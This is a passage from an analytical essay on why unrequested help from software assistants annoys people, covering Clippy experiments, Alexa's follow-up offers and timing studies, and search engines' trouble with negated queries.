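Only the difference for "worthwhile" was statistically significant, and Xiao and colleagues advise against giving it much weight because they ran so many tests. The low agreement with "intrusive" and "annoying" in both groups is more informative, since these were the usual complaints about Clippy. Of the 15 students who received suggestions, 12 liked them, and one of the other three complained that there were too few.

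The suggestions did not measurably improve the students' work. Editing took an average of 874 seconds with the suggestions, 869 with an assistant that only answered questions and 805 with the manual, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The groups also remembered about the same number of commands. People evidently liked help that did them little measurable good, which is a reason to be careful with satisfaction ratings.

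Of the 18 students whose assistant only answered questions, just four liked the idea of adding suggestions. Every student in both groups knew Clippy, and their opinions of it were decidedly negative. Xiao and colleagues suspect that experience with Clippy made people dislike the idea, even though students who received good suggestions mostly liked them.

The experiment is strong evidence against the view that people reject any character that offers help without being asked. It can't show which of Clippy's faults mattered most, because the simulated assistant avoided several of them at once. The assistant also spoke its suggestions aloud, so a student could ignore one and keep typing.

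### When half the suggestions were irrelevant

In a 2004 study, Xiao and colleagues deliberately made the help worse. They divided 51 students into five groups of about ten. For one group, half of the unrequested suggestions were unrelated to what the student was doing. A student who was deleting a line character by character might get a tip on how to move down a line.

The irrelevant suggestions made surprisingly little difference. On a scale where 7 was best, students rated the usefulness of the suggestions at 4.2, compared with 4.6 when all of them were relevant. They didn't find the assistant significantly more annoying either. Wrong answers to their own questions lowered ratings more. When half the answers were wrong, the rating for answers fell from 6.4 to 4.6. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people don't expect unrequested suggestions always to be right. One student thought that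 fumbling with the keys might have misled the computer.

Some students also criticized suggestions that the researchers considered relevant. Of the 31 who received only relevant suggestions and had no help screen, nine thought some were irrelevant. Four of these nine said the advice came too late, after they had done the job the long way, and three found it distracting in the middle of a task.

If irrelevant suggestions do so little harm, poor relevance alone probably does not explain why people hated Clippy. But the study could easily have missed a real difference of one point, because the groups were small and ratings of the suggestions typically varied by almost two points from person to person. The editing also took less than half an hour, and people may forgive a few irrelevant remarks in that time but come to resent them over months of use.

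### The character and the sense of control

In the 2004 study, students who liked the assistant's face more tended to rate the assistant as friendlier and more intelligent. The quality of its help had little to do with these ratings. About half of the students liked the face, while others disliked it, including one who said it looked like a zombie. The link between the face and the ratings is a correlation, and students who already liked the assistant may have judged its face more kindly.

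*Even Early Focus Groups Hated Clippy* (2015), an article in The Atlantic, cites a documentary in which Roz Ho, who worked at Microsoft, recalls that women in focus groups thought the Office characters were leering at them. According to the article, the engineers were willing to throw out this expensive research because it didn't match what they expected. Office then shipped with ten male characters and two female ones.

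EEJournal's *New study investigates why we hate Digital assistants like Clippy* describes an experiment in the Journal of Consumer Research that came closer to isolating the effect of a face. Several hundred students played puzzle games on a computer and could click on an icon for help. The help was the same for everyone, but students who received it from a smiling face felt less in control and enjoyed the game less. Since they had asked for the help, bad timing can't explain the difference. A face can make even wanted help less pleasant, at least in a game where people want to solve the puzzle themselves.

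Xiao and colleagues also cite a 2000 study in which people whose on-screen character monitored them were more anxious and made more mistakes than people whose character ignored them. The Assistant's designers made it detect when the user stopped typing, partly so that it would seem alive. Some users may have felt that it was watching them.

A few people dislike any help they didn't ask for. Four students in the 2004 study called the unrequested suggestions interfering or annoying, even though they were relevant. One explained that "the whole concept is that you are controlling everything" and admitted ignoring commands that might have helped in the long run. The best remedy for people like this is to let them turn the suggestions off.

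### Nass and the rude acquaintance

Clifford Nass, whose research with Byron Reeves had inspired Bob's characters, thought that Clippy failed because it was rude. In 1998 Microsoft asked him to show that the Assistant could be improved. In *How I Made Clippy Lovable* (2010), Nass describes asking how people would judge a human who behaved like Clippy. Clippy kept offering to help users with letters no matter how often they refused. When someone rephrased a question after a useless answer, it gave the same answer again. It never learned users' names or preferences, however long they had used it.

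Nass thought that correcting these habits would take advanced artificial intelligence, so he tried a social trick instead. A new version of Clippy asked whether each piece of help had been useful. If the user said no, Clippy said it was angry too and opened an email to Microsoft's support manager with the subject "Your help system needs work!" It then urged the user to make the complaint tougher. According to Nass, the 25 people who saw this version loved it, including one who had hated the original.

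Sharing a grievance evidently made Clippy more likeable, at least for a while, although its help was no better. But Nass describes no comparison group, and the joke might have become tiresome with repetition. The new version also let people answer back, which may have restored some of their sense of control. Nass was not a neutral judge either, because he had consulted on the Office project. He blames the execution, which leaves intact the theory that people treat computers as social beings.

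Most of the rudeness on Nass's list occurred because the Assistant had no model of the user. A polite person stops offering help with letters after a refusal because the refusal shows that the help isn't needed. If the Assistant had learned from refusals, it would have become more polite and better at judging when help was needed.

A program could have learned from refusals just by counting them, without advanced artificial intelligence. Suppose that 70 out of 100 people want help with half of their letters, and the other 30 never want any. On the first letter, 35% want help, which is just above the 30% threshold for asking in the earlier example. The 65 people who refuse include 35 who sometimes want help. On average, half of those 35 will want help with the next letter, so the chance that someone who has refused once will want it is 17.5 out of 65, or 27%, which is too low to ask again.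 After three refusals, the chance is 11%.

### What one-off tests can miss

Microsoft tested the Assistant heavily before release. Sinofsky writes in Hardcore Software that from early 1994 the Office team studied reactions in several countries, varying its size, sounds, amount of animation and frequency of appearance. Participants observed through one-way glass were often surprised by the character, but praised it more often than "most would believe today". Highly technical users were much more hostile. Some immediately wanted to turn it off, and others said it might suit other people but not them.

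Kevan Atteberry, who drew Clippy, remembers choosing among about 250 characters over six months with help from Stanford social psychologists. In Dice's *Corpse of Microsoft's Clippy Still Offers Valuable Lessons* (2019), he says focus groups found the paperclip the most trustworthy, engaging and endearing. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ho's account, because people can prefer one character to the others without wanting any of them on the screen while they work.

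Tests of this kind are especially likely to miss a fault that grows with repetition. In RGB Filter's *Learning from Clippy*, Nass said that the letter prompt was fine the first time and acceptable the second, but not the twentieth. The first offer can be useful because people learn from it that Word has a letter feature. Later offers are just as relevant but less necessary, because people already know about the feature.

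Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the first offer is worth 7 units to someone and each later one subtracts 3. A test with a single letter would record a gain of 7. By the fourth letter the total is −2, and after a year of weekly letters it is −146. The test would measure the first reaction correctly but give the wrong idea of what regular use of the Assistant was like. According to *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, a post from SIGCIS, a society for historians of computing, Pratley described the problem as optimizing for first-time use.

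Novelty can mislead in the same way. Jensen Harris, who later worked on the redesign of Office, recalls in Microsoft's *New Rectangles to the Rescue?* (2006) that he first used the Assistant as a student and kept it on for a while to look cool. A few months later, everyone had it and he had papers to write, so he switched it off for good. People testing software in a laboratory also have less to lose from an interruption than someone with a deadline.

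### Off by default, then gone

Users could turn the Assistant off from the start, but it didn't always stay off. One of the Georgia Tech students complained that it always came back. He was happy with it only once, when he typed "how do I make you go away?" and got a useful answer. Pratley acknowledged problems that "made it come back sometimes", which Microsoft didn't fix until Office XP.

On 11 April 2001, Microsoft (2001) announced that the Assistant would be off by default in Office XP, due out on 31 May. A product manager said the new version was "so easy to use that Clippy is no longer necessary, or useful". Microsoft mocked the character in its advertising, and its anti-Clippy website drew about 22 million page views, according to Computerwoche's *Microsoft turns 35*. Office 2007 removed the Assistant.

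Microsoft's official explanation in 2001 was that users no longer needed the help, partly because of improvements such as the Task Pane, a panel of commands at the side of the window. Five years later, Harris wrote that Task Panes had given people yet another place to search and had "just added complexity to the product". Harris's criticism undermines the claim that Office had become too simple to need an assistant.

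Other Microsoft employees gave different explanations. In 2004 Pratley described three camps. The researchers reportedly blamed the implementation, many people in Office thought that even an ideal implementation would not have worked well enough, and others believed it needed only a little more work. In 2005 Sinofsky, in Microsoft's *More about learning from the past*, called the split between users who loved the Assistant and those who hated it "one of those puzzles we will never understand". He also said the team had learned that customers don't like to be "clowned around with".

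Microsoft later said it had been "just ahead of our time". Office Watch's *Microsoft revises Clippy history* rejects this claim, arguing that the company knew before the release that Clippy would be unpopular and ignored the objections. In his memoir, Sinofsky doesn't accept that the Assistant was ahead of its time either. He now thinks people were slowed down by the fear that one wrong step could undo hours of work, rather than by complexity, and that children who grew up with computers didn't share this fear. If he is right, the Assistant misjudged a more basic need. Suggesting more commands does little for someone who is afraid to try them, whereas making mistakes easier to reverse would help.

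### From nuisance to joke

Around 2002 or 2003, students Sinofsky met on recruiting trips stopped mocking the Assistant and started saying they missed it, or at least its dog character. Microsoft's *Attention all humorless technaheads* (2016) reports that in 2015 someone used a Microsoft feedback form to protest the loss of the cat. This affection is poor evidence that the Assistant's offers of help were useful, because people can enjoy remembering a character that no longer interrupts them.

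Clippy also became a way of criticizing newer assistants. In *Intelligent Failures* (2019), Baym, Shifman and colleagues studied 1,148 Clippy memes from five websites. They found that the jokes contrast different kinds of intelligence. In the memes, Clippy is often too good at one kind but lacks interpersonal intelligence, which includes noticing how others feel and when to leave them alone. It comes between users and their work, or between users and other people. They also argue that Clippy's inability to recognize its limits gives it a personality, which they contrast with the compliant, female-gendered characters of Siri, Alexa and Microsoft's Cortana.

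The comparison to Clippy works even for people who never used Office 97, because they can recognize an unwanted offer. When Meta put a button under Facebook posts in 2024 that offered to explain what a friend had written, Prospect's *Are there any humans left on the internet?* (2024) said that "Clippy is everywhere". By then the name stood for a general complaint about unrequested help. The memes are good evidence of what that complaint is, but they can't show how much each fault bothered people in 1997.

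### Separating the explanations

Repetition alone doesn't make people hate unrequested help, but it is more likely to when each offer demands attention. The yellow bar that had announced Word's letter feature never became notorious. Word also underlines misspelled words in red, which is unrequested and happens far more often than the letter prompt did. SIGCIS praises the red line because people can deal with it whenever they like.

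These comparisons can't separate the effect of the character from the effect of the interruption, because the yellow bar and the red line have no face and don't require an answer. Four students in the 2004 study disliked Clippy because they had to deal with its text balloon, whereas they could ignore a spoken suggestion. Others disliked the paperclip but were happy with the dog.

The evidence also does not show how much of the anger would have remained if the letter prompt had appeared only once. To find out, Microsoft would have had to give people different versions of Office for several months, with and without the character, and with prompts that either stopped or continued after a refusal. The Georgia Tech experiments show that people can like a character that offers help unasked, but their participants used it for less than half an hour.

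## Siri, Google Now and Alexa: commands without context, and offers nobody asked for

Apple put Siri on the iPhone in October 2011, less than five years after Office 2007 dropped the Office Assistant. Siri avoided some of the Assistant's faults. It had a voice but no face, and it normally stayed silent until someone held down a button and spoke. Google Now followed in 2012. Amazon released Alexa, the assistant in its Echo speakers, in 2014.

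A program that only answers requests doesn't have to decide when people want help, but it still has to work out what each request is about. The voice assistants of the 2010s were bad at this whenever the answer depended on something the person had just said.

### From speech to a command

These assistants first turned speech into text, then matched the text to the closest command on a fixed list, such as giving a weather forecast or setting a timer. Developers call these commands intents. Each intent has slots for the details it needs, such as a place and a day for a forecast or a length of time for a timer. The assistant filled the slots with words from the request, used defaults for anything missing, and passed the result to the service that did the job. Fortune (2024) reports that the original Alexa drew on pre-determined responses and that Amazon hadn't built it for back-and-forth conversation.

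Suppose Ana asks for today's weather in Porto and then says, "What about tomorrow?" The second question contains a day but nothing that matches a command. To answer it, the program has to reuse the request for Porto's weather and change only the day.

| Words | Intent | Place | Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What's the weather in Porto today?" | forecast | Porto | today |
| "What about tomorrow?", taken alone | none | none | tomorrow |
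| "What about tomorrow?", with the first request carried over | forecast | Porto | tomorrow |

Always carrying over the last intent would cause different mistakes. If Ana had set a reminder to buy an umbrella between the two questions, "What about tomorrow?" could mean tomorrow's forecast or moving the reminder to tomorrow. The assistant would assume she meant the reminder, though she might still have been thinking about the weather.

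### What regular users expected

A PhD student told two Microsoft researchers that when he asked Siri about today's weather and then about tomorrow's, it offered to search the web for the words "what about tomorrow". *Like Having a Really bad PA* (Luger and Sellen, 2016) reports their interviews with him and 13 other people, held by phone or Skype between November 2014 and February 2015. All 14 had used a voice assistant regularly for at least a month. Ten used Siri, five Google Now and one Microsoft's Cortana, with two using both Siri and Google Now.

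Most of the 14 users expected an assistant to remember what they had just been doing with it. They started with ordinary sentences, such as asking whether to take an umbrella, and cut them down to keywords when those failed. Most gave up on a task after it failed two to six times, then used the assistant only for simple jobs such as reminders.

The users mainly wanted help while their hands or eyes were busy with cycling, driving or small children, so they all regarded a list of web results on the screen as a failure. The results might well have been relevant, but someone on a bicycle couldn't use them. Sarah, a magazine editor who worked at home with two small children, said she had repeatedly had to stop what she was doing and type the request instead. She had largely given up on Siri, and the comparison to a bad personal assistant in the paper's title came from her.

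The interviewees complained more often about the assistant mishearing words or misunderstanding commands than about it losing context. All but one of the women said it couldn't dependably recognize their voices. For many of the interviewees, the assistant would still have failed even if it had remembered the whole conversation.

Luger and Sellen think jokes made the disappointment worse. All but one of the interviewees had begun by playing with the assistant, and its scripted jokes worked well. People without much technical knowledge then expected the same cleverness when they asked for something useful. Google Now had less of a personality, and its users had more accurate expectations, but there were only five of them, so this could be chance.

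Half of the interviewees said they didn't know what their assistant could do. Dan, a consultant, complained that Google Now had "a captive audience" and could have given him a few examples. Andy, who worked in telecare, was delighted that Siri read out a message and then asked whether he wanted to reply. He hadn't asked for that offer, but it concerned the message he had just heard and saved him from pressing a button.

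These are recollections from a small group of mostly British people, so they give a good idea of which faults users noticed but not of how often the assistants failed.

### Google Now's cards

Google Now was also meant to anticipate what people needed. It used their location, calendar and past searches to choose cards, small panels of information on the phone's screen. A card could show someone when to leave for an appointment, given the traffic, or whether a flight they had searched for was on time.

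An appointment with an address is much stronger evidence of a need than a greeting at the top of a letter, because nearly everyone with an appointment has to get there. It is weaker evidence of what the person already knows. Someone who has driven the route for ten years doesn't need directions, but may need to hear about an accident on it.

A wrong card also did little harm if it sat in a list until the person looked at it, so Google Now could set a low threshold for showing cards. Luger and Sellen's interviewees used Google Now mostly for spoken searches, and their comments provide little evidence of how accurate the cards' predictions were.

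### How Alexa guessed a second goal

The first Echo speakers had no screen to show cards on, so Alexa had to make its offers aloud. In November 2020, Amazon engineers Anjishnu Kumar and Anand Rathi described a new feature that inferred "latent goals", meaning goals that a request implies but doesn't state. If someone asks how long to steep tea, Alexa can answer "five minutes" and then offer to set a five-minute timer. Until then, as The Spoon pointed out, people had to ask for the timer separately and repeat the number.

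Alexa found such pairs by looking at what people tend to ask for next. One of its measures was pointwise mutual information, which compares how common a request is after a particular first request with how common it is overall:

PMI = log₂ [ p(second request | first request) / p(second request) ].

In an invented example, timers make up 5% of all requests but 40% of those that follow a question about tea, so the ratio is 8 and the PMI is 3. With the values from the first section, asking is worthwhile above a probability of 30%, so Alexa should offer the timer.

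But a high PMI doesn't mean that most people want the second thing. If one request in 100,000 is for chicken noises, but the figure is one in 1,000 among people who have just asked for chicken recipes, the ratio is 100 and the PMI is about 6.6, more than twice that of tea and timers. Yet 999 out of 1,000 people who asked for the recipes don't want chicken noises.

An early prototype made this mistake. When a customer asked for "recipes for chicken", it replied, "Do you want me to play chicken sounds?" Kumar and Rathi don't explain why. The shared word "chicken" may have misled it, since the system also checked whether two goals had a name or value in common, such as the five minutes that tea and timers share.

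They concluded that some conversations are unsuitable for such offers, and used a separate "trigger model" to decide whether Alexa should suggest anything. This was a neural network that based its decision on the text of the current session and on whether the customer had accepted suggestions before. Lumière had also decided separately what to offer and whether to offer it. Unlike the Office Assistant, Alexa could now take a person's past refusals into account.

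If a suggestion passed the trigger model, another part of the system copied in details from the conversation, including Alexa's own answers, so that the timer was already set to five minutes. The system then tracked how each kind of suggestion performed and automatically dropped those that performed badly. Engineers call this bandit learning, after the gambler who tries several slot machines and keeps playing the ones that pay.

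The post doesn't define what it means for recommendations to be "helping". The only result it gives is that customers used some developers' skills more. Skills are Alexa's equivalent of apps, and there were more than 100,000 of them. Higher use shows that some people accepted the offers, but the post gives no acceptance rate, so it's unclear how many others sat through them.

Some of the offers also stretched the idea of a latent goal. In examples from SiliconANGLE (2020), a history question leads Alexa to offer a skill with history quizzes, and a question about a share price leads it to offer a finance skill. Someone who asks for the date of a battle may have no further goal, and a quiz on the same subject wouldn't help with what they were doing. Gizmodo's *Amazon’s Alexa Can Now Ask You Follow-Up Questions* joked that Amazon was responding to customers who had demanded an Alexa that talked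 even more.

### "By the way"

Many of the offers that people complained about began with "By the way". The technology journalist Stacey Higginbotham noticed a sudden increase in early 2021. Her article *Alexa, stop spamming me. Hey Google, you too* (2021) describes three or four unrelated remarks from her Amazon and Google speakers within a few days. Most of them promoted the speakers' features, and one asked her to rate a product she had bought. Another user asked Alexa for the weather in Philadelphia, where he was going to meet his new granddaughter, and got an offer to buy toys.

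The toys might have interested a new grandfather, but they had nothing to do with the forecast. Other offers were on topic but of doubtful use. Gear Patrol's *How to Stop Alexa from Asking Annoying Follow-Up Questions* mentions Alexa offering the next few days' forecast after a request for today's weather. It also mentions Alexa offering alarms for the rest of the week after a request for one the next morning, which someone getting up early for a single flight wouldn't need.

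Kumar and Rathi's post explains how Alexa came to offer a timer with the tea, but it isn't clear that the same system chose the toys. An Amazon spokesman told Higginbotham only that the company had undisclosed ways of choosing the most relevant features to mention.

Higginbotham did like one kind of unrequested remark, Alexa's "Hunches", which point out things such as a porch light still on when the household seems to be going to bed. The light was relevant at that moment, and she might have forgotten it. She had also enabled Hunches herself, which may be partly why she liked them.

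She had yelled "Screw you, Alexa!" after an earlier shopping suggestion. *Did you know Alexa's annoying suggestions can be turned off?*, in Tom's Guide, describes finding the remarks harmless and even cute at first, but soon shouting at the speaker regularly. Nass had described the same change in people's reactions to Clippy's letter prompt. Unlike Clippy, Alexa has no googly eyes and doesn't cover up anyone's document, so people can evidently come to hate unrequested offers without an animated character. But Alexa does have a name and a human voice, and some of the anger may be directed at those.

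Speech can make an unwanted offer harder to ignore. The students in Xiao and colleagues' study could keep typing while the simulated assistant talked, but a person who asks Alexa a question is listening for the answer. A six-second offer after a three-second answer would triple the length of the exchange. A Lifehacker writer (2024) heard what amounted to commercials while turning off the lights to go to sleep.

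All this evidence comes from journalists and from people who complained online. Someone who gladly accepts a tea timer has little reason to write about it, so the complaints can't show what share of owners disliked the offers.

### Getting Alexa to stop

Priya Anand of Bloomberg Businessweek wrote in December 2021 that there was no easy way to turn off Alexa's suggestions, though changing several settings could reduce them. Pixel Envy's *Internal Amazon Documents Indicate Limitations in User Exploration of Voice-Controlled Devices* quotes the passage. One of the settings was "Things to Try", according to Fox News' *How to turn off Amazon Alexa device notifications*. Another was Brief Mode, which makes Alexa say less and sometimes play a short sound instead of speaking.

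By 2024 people could also say "Alexa, stop by the way". The Lifehacker writer had already told Alexa not to suggest things, which had no effect, and then learned the right words from Reddit. So Alexa acted on a refusal, like any other request, only if it matched a command on the list.

Accounts differ on whether the spoken command stops Alexa's suggestions permanently. Tom's Guide reports Amazon's assurance that it does, and Lifehacker had heard no more suggestions by the time its article was written. But Livingetc's *How to Stop Alexa Suggestions* advises setting Alexa to run the command automatically every day. If that is necessary, the suggestions kept coming back, as the Office Assistant had.

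### Discovery and money

Amazon had a respectable reason for the offers. Its spokesman told Higginbotham that voice control is like "an infinitely horizontal menu", because people can't look through a list of what is available. Luger and Sellen's interviews support this, and Dan had asked for something much like "By the way".

Internal planning documents from 2018 to 2021, seen by Bloomberg Businessweek, show that Amazon was worried about how little people did with Alexa. In some years, 15% to 25% of new users were no longer active in their second week, according to *Alexa, Why Are You Still Here?* (Anand, 2021). New users had discovered within three hours half the features they would ever use, according to a memo cited in *Alexa Faces Uphill Battle to Hold User Interest* (2021).

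Amazon disputed this, saying the three-hour figure dated from 2016 and was no longer accurate, that the vast majority of customers were still active after a month, and that use was growing. Pixel Envy adds that some people who stopped in January had received the speaker as a Christmas present and may never have wanted it.

Amazon also needed people to spend money, because it sold Echo speakers cheaply and expected to earn the money back elsewhere. Kanebridge News' *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions* compares this strategy to Gillette's. A 2018 projection put the loss at $5 per device in 2021. Customers mostly set timers, played music and asked simple questions, which brought in little. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Amazon had lost more than $25 billion on devices, including Kindles and other products, between 2017 and 2021. A former senior employee,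 quoted in Quartz's *Alexa is losing Amazon billions of dollars*, recalled worrying that Amazon had hired 10,000 people and ended up with "a smart timer". Amazon replied that customers were using hundreds of millions of its devices, and that it knew "no greater measure of success", according to Newser's *You're Not Using Alexa the Way Amazon Wants* (2024).

A company in this position has reason to make offers that most people will refuse. As with the paid subscription in the first section, a few sales can outweigh a lot of mild annoyance from the company's point of view. This plausibly explains the toys. It explains the extra alarms less well, since they earn Amazon nothing directly, and a poor guess about what people needed seems more likely in that case. The documents journalists have described establish the financial pressure, but not how Alexa's software weighed a possible sale against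 a customer's irritation.

Annoyance hurts the company too. Anand suggests it might explain why some people unplug the speaker and throw it in a closet.

### When people at home are willing to listen

An offer can also fail because it comes at a bad moment. To find out which moments are good, Cha, Kim and colleagues put a home-made smart speaker in 20 shared dormitory rooms in South Korea for a week (*Hello There! Is Now a Good Time to Talk?*, 2020). The speaker asked the 40 students living there, "Is now a good time to talk?", and they answered yes or no and said what they were doing. It asked about every 20 minutes, or sooner if its camera detected movement and at least 15 minutes had passed since the last question.

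Of 3,500 usable answers, 53% were yes, but the share varied enormously with the activity:

| Activity | Answered yes |
|---|---|
| Just back from outside the building | 98% |
| Using a phone or the internet | 92% |
| Resting | 85% |
| Doing chores | 85% |
| Watching videos | 72% |
| Playing video games | 36% |
| Working or studying | 21% |
| Preparing to sleep | 11% |

Breaks between activities were especially good times to ask. When the speaker asked at random times during work or study, only 18% of answers were yes, compared with 73% when students were moving about just before starting, though the second figure comes from only 41 answers. People entering the room nearly always agreed to talk, while those leaving agreed about a third of the time.

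Other people in the room also mattered, because they could hear the smart speaker. A roommate's presence made little difference overall, but 29 of the 40 students said they preferred not to talk if the roommate was asleep.

The low figure for bedtime fits the Lifehacker writer's complaint. Alexa made its offers right after a request, when somebody was sure to be there and listening. But people who ask for the lights to be turned off are often about to go to sleep, and bedtime was one of the worst times to start a conversation in Cha and colleagues' study.

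The students judged only the timing. The researchers had told them to imagine a useful service that would take several turns of conversation, such as reordering toilet paper, but the speaker never offered one. If one student in five wanted a particular offer, regardless of the timing, an offer made at a random moment would be both wanted and well timed about 11% of the time. Even for students who had just come home, the figure would be only about 20%, below the 30% at which asking was worthwhile in the earlier example, so good timing would not be enough to justify the offer. Families also differ from students in dormitories, who didn't cook in their rooms and had no children to look after.

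How much initiative people want from a smart speaker also depends on the subject. Luria, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Social Boundaries for Personal Agents in the Interpersonal Space of the Home*, showed picture stories about a future home assistant to 54 people from 18 families. Depending on the situation, people wanted it to speak only when spoken to, to volunteer information without advice, or to offer advice as well, but nobody wanted it to enforce a decision. One parent wanted parenting advice only on request, but expected the assistant to speak up unasked if it learned that their teenager was drinking beer. A single on/off setting for all suggestions can't accommodate preferences like these. The families were reacting to stories, though, and might feel differently after a month with a real device.

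### After the move to large language models

A large language model, a network trained on text to produce text, handles Ana's follow-up question quite easily because it receives the earlier conversation along with her new words. It doesn't have to match "What about tomorrow?" to a command without that context. Amazon set out to rebuild Alexa this way, but the work took longer than planned. According to Fortune, internal documents listed at least three dates in 2024 for announcing the new version, and all of them passed without an announcement.

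Apple and Google had similar plans. In June 2024 Apple promised a Siri that would make better use of personal context. It postponed the release in March 2025, and announced in January 2026 that its next models would be based on Google's Gemini. Google began replacing Google Assistant with Gemini on home speakers in October 2025, and delayed completing the change on phones until 2026.

Alexa+, Amazon's new version of Alexa, costs $20 a month but is free for Prime members. By early 2026 Amazon was updating Prime members' speakers automatically, and Vice reports that some were unhappy about it. Amazon could have asked them first. Horvitz's rule reserves acting without asking for cases of near certainty.

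Assistants have become better at conversation, but the reason for their unwanted offers remains. Ars Technica's *Alexa’s survival hinges on you buying more expensive Amazon devices* (2025) describes Alexa+ as Amazon's attempt to make the assistant finally pay for itself. The journalist Casey Newton, quoted by Futurism, asked Alexa+ what it could do and accepted its offer to explore Gen Z music trends. He expected to hear about the music or listen to some of it, but Alexa+ told him about podcasts on Amazon Music. It had followed the conversation, but he still felt that it was trying to sell him something.

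Amazon has added full-screen advertisements to the Echo Show, including some for Alexa+ itself. *Amazon’s giant ads have ruined the Echo Show* describes them as worse than the spoken suggestions, because those came only after someone had talked to the device.

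## Google Search and simple tasks it handled badly

A list of web links was little use to people who talked to Siri while cycling or minding children, but it often suits someone at a desk, who can look over the results and decide what to open. Although Google Search responds only when someone enters a query, it can still misjudge what they need, because it usually has little information about the task behind the query.

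### Ranking pages for a query

A search engine scores the pages in its index for how well they match the query and lists them in order of score. Researchers usually evaluate such a list by having people label which pages are relevant to the query. In one common measure, a relevant page in position i earns

1 / log₂(i + 1)

points, which is 1 point in first place, 0.5 in third and 0.33 in seventh. Dividing the total by the highest total possible gives a score between 0 and 1, known as nDCG.

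This formula doesn't include the person's task. Suppose a delivery driver wants the car with the most cargo space for its length. A page that gives the Jeep Wrangler's length gets the top score for the query "jeep wrangler length", but the driver still needs three more measurements and two divisions to compare the Jeep with one other car. Cole and colleagues proposed judging search by usefulness because of gaps like this.

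Ranking by topic has an advantage when the task is unclear. Suppose that 40% of people who type "caramelized onions" want a cooking time, 35% want a recipe and 25% want to know why onions turn brown. A single answer can satisfy at most 40% of them, but a list with one good page for each purpose can satisfy everybody if they just glance past a few unwanted links.

### "Shirt without stripes"

In 2020 people noticed that searching Google for "shirt without stripes" brought up mostly striped shirts. The results were about shirts and stripes but useless to anyone who wanted to buy a plain shirt.

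A program that matches words can easily make this mistake. A shop's page for a striped shirt contains both "shirt" and "stripes", whereas a page for a plain one probably has "plain" or "solid blue" instead of "stripes". "Without" appears on so many pages that it carries little weight, so the page for the striped shirt matches the query better.

Comparing meanings instead of words doesn't necessarily help. Many newer systems use a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts about similar things get similar numbers. In a simplified version with one number for shirts and one for stripes, a striped shirt would be (1, 1) and a plain one (1, 0). A search for a shirt without stripes mentions both, so the network might turn it into (1, 0.9). The system then scores each shirt by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the products, which gives 1.9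 for the striped shirt and 1 for the plain one. To rank the plain shirt first, the network would have to give the query a negative number for stripes, such as (1, −0.9), which would lower the striped shirt's score to 0.1.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Hey Google. I Want Vegetables That Start With A, Not C!* (2017) shows Google answering a request for vegetables that start with A with a list of vegetables that start with C. Google got the topic right but ignored the requested letter. A search specialist blamed RankBrain, one of Google's machine-learning systems, but the article leaves the cause open.

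### How well ranking models handle "not"

Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme (2023), in *NevIR*, measured how often ranking models overlook a negation. They collected 2,556 pairs of paragraphs that differ in a negation. In one pair, the first paragraph says that stainless steel replaced nickel in low-value coins except in the United States and Canada, and the second says that it replaced nickel there too. For each paragraph, crowdworkers wrote a question that the other paragraph couldn't answer. A model passes a pair only if it ranks the right paragraph first for both questions, so random guessing would pass 25% of pairs.

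Most models did worse than guessing. They tended to rank the same paragraph first for both questions, which gets one question right but always fails the pair. Three people who each tried ten pairs made no mistakes.

Two years later, van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, confirmed the original scores and added newer models:

| How the model compares a question with a paragraph | Best score, 2023 | Best score, 2025 |
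|---|---|---|
| Weighted words | 8.7% | 9.9% |
| One vector for each text | 11.1% | 39.0% |
| One vector for each word or part of a word | 19.7% | 19.8% |
| Reading both texts together | 50.6% | 65.2% |
| Large language model putting the results in order | – | 77.3% |

The models in the last two rows are also the slowest. A search engine can compute a vector for every page in advance and compare it with a new query almost instantly. A model that reads the query and the page together has to reread the page for every query. Search engines can therefore use such models only on a short list of candidates that a faster method has already selected.

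Training on negation helped, but it could damage ordinary ranking. After van den Elsen and colleagues trained one single-vector model on NevIR's examples, its score rose from 11% to about 50%. But when a query named a person, the model sometimes ranked pages about other well-known people higher. The training also didn't help with a separate set of questions that exclude something, such as which flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands. Those questions are closer to the shirt query than most of NevIR, where the negation is usually in the documents.

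*Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* (Degenhart, Timman and colleagues, 2026) tested queries that combine conditions with "and", "or" and "but not". The documents list what each of 50,000 invented people likes, and a typical query is for people who like Thin Mints but not the Los Angeles Rams. The single-vector model that did best on NevIR found an average of only 9% of the right people in its first 100 results. A word-matching method found 84%, helped by queries and documents using exactly the same names, which shop pages and their customers' searches rarely do. Queries with an exclusion were especially hard across the different methods.

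When the researchers put all the right people on the short list, a large language model ranked them almost perfectly, with an nDCG of up to 0.97 for the first five places. A language model could probably pick out the plain shirts too, but only if the first search, which takes less computing power, had put some on the list.

Subtracting the excluded topic, as in the toy example, looks like an obvious solution. Degenhart and colleagues tested a method that adds and subtracts vectors in this way, and on their mixture of queries it found 37% of the right people, compared with 61% for the same model without the arithmetic. *NSFL* (2026) describes a more successful variant. For "shirt without stripes", it would also score each page for "shirt with stripes", then double the first score and subtract the second. In an invented example:

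| Page | Score for "without stripes" | Score for "with stripes" | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped shirt | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Plain shirt | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The adjustment moves the plain shirt into first place. It raised scores on NevIR by 19% to 25%, but NevIR pairs each negated question with a counterpart for comparison. A search engine would have to recognize the negation and write the counterpart itself. *E-SENS* (2026) adds a step that separates out the excluded part of a query, but this requires an extra score and a second ranking, and the method fails if the separation goes wrong.

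These are tests of research models, while Google's engine combines many methods. The results for shirts and vegetables are also several years old, so they can't show what the same searches would return today.

### The onion answer

For some queries, Google displays an extract from one page, called a featured snippet, above the links. In 2012, after reading yet another recipe that allowed about 10 minutes for caramelizing onions, the journalist Tom Scocca timed the process and wrote in Slate that it takes at least 28 minutes and possibly 45. According to Gizmodo's *Google’s Algorithm Is Lying to You About Onions*, when he asked Google in 2017 how long it takes, the snippet came from his own Slate article but gave the time as "about 5 minutes".

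An article that refutes a false cooking time has to state that time. A program looking for a short phrase that could answer "how long" may choose the false time, because the sentence that rejects it is elsewhere on the page.

Google's ranking had worked well. Scocca's article was an excellent page for someone planning dinner, and anyone who read it would have known to start early. The extract was relevant and covered something the cook needed to know, but it was wrong. Better judgement of what was relevant, interesting or needed would not have prevented this mistake.

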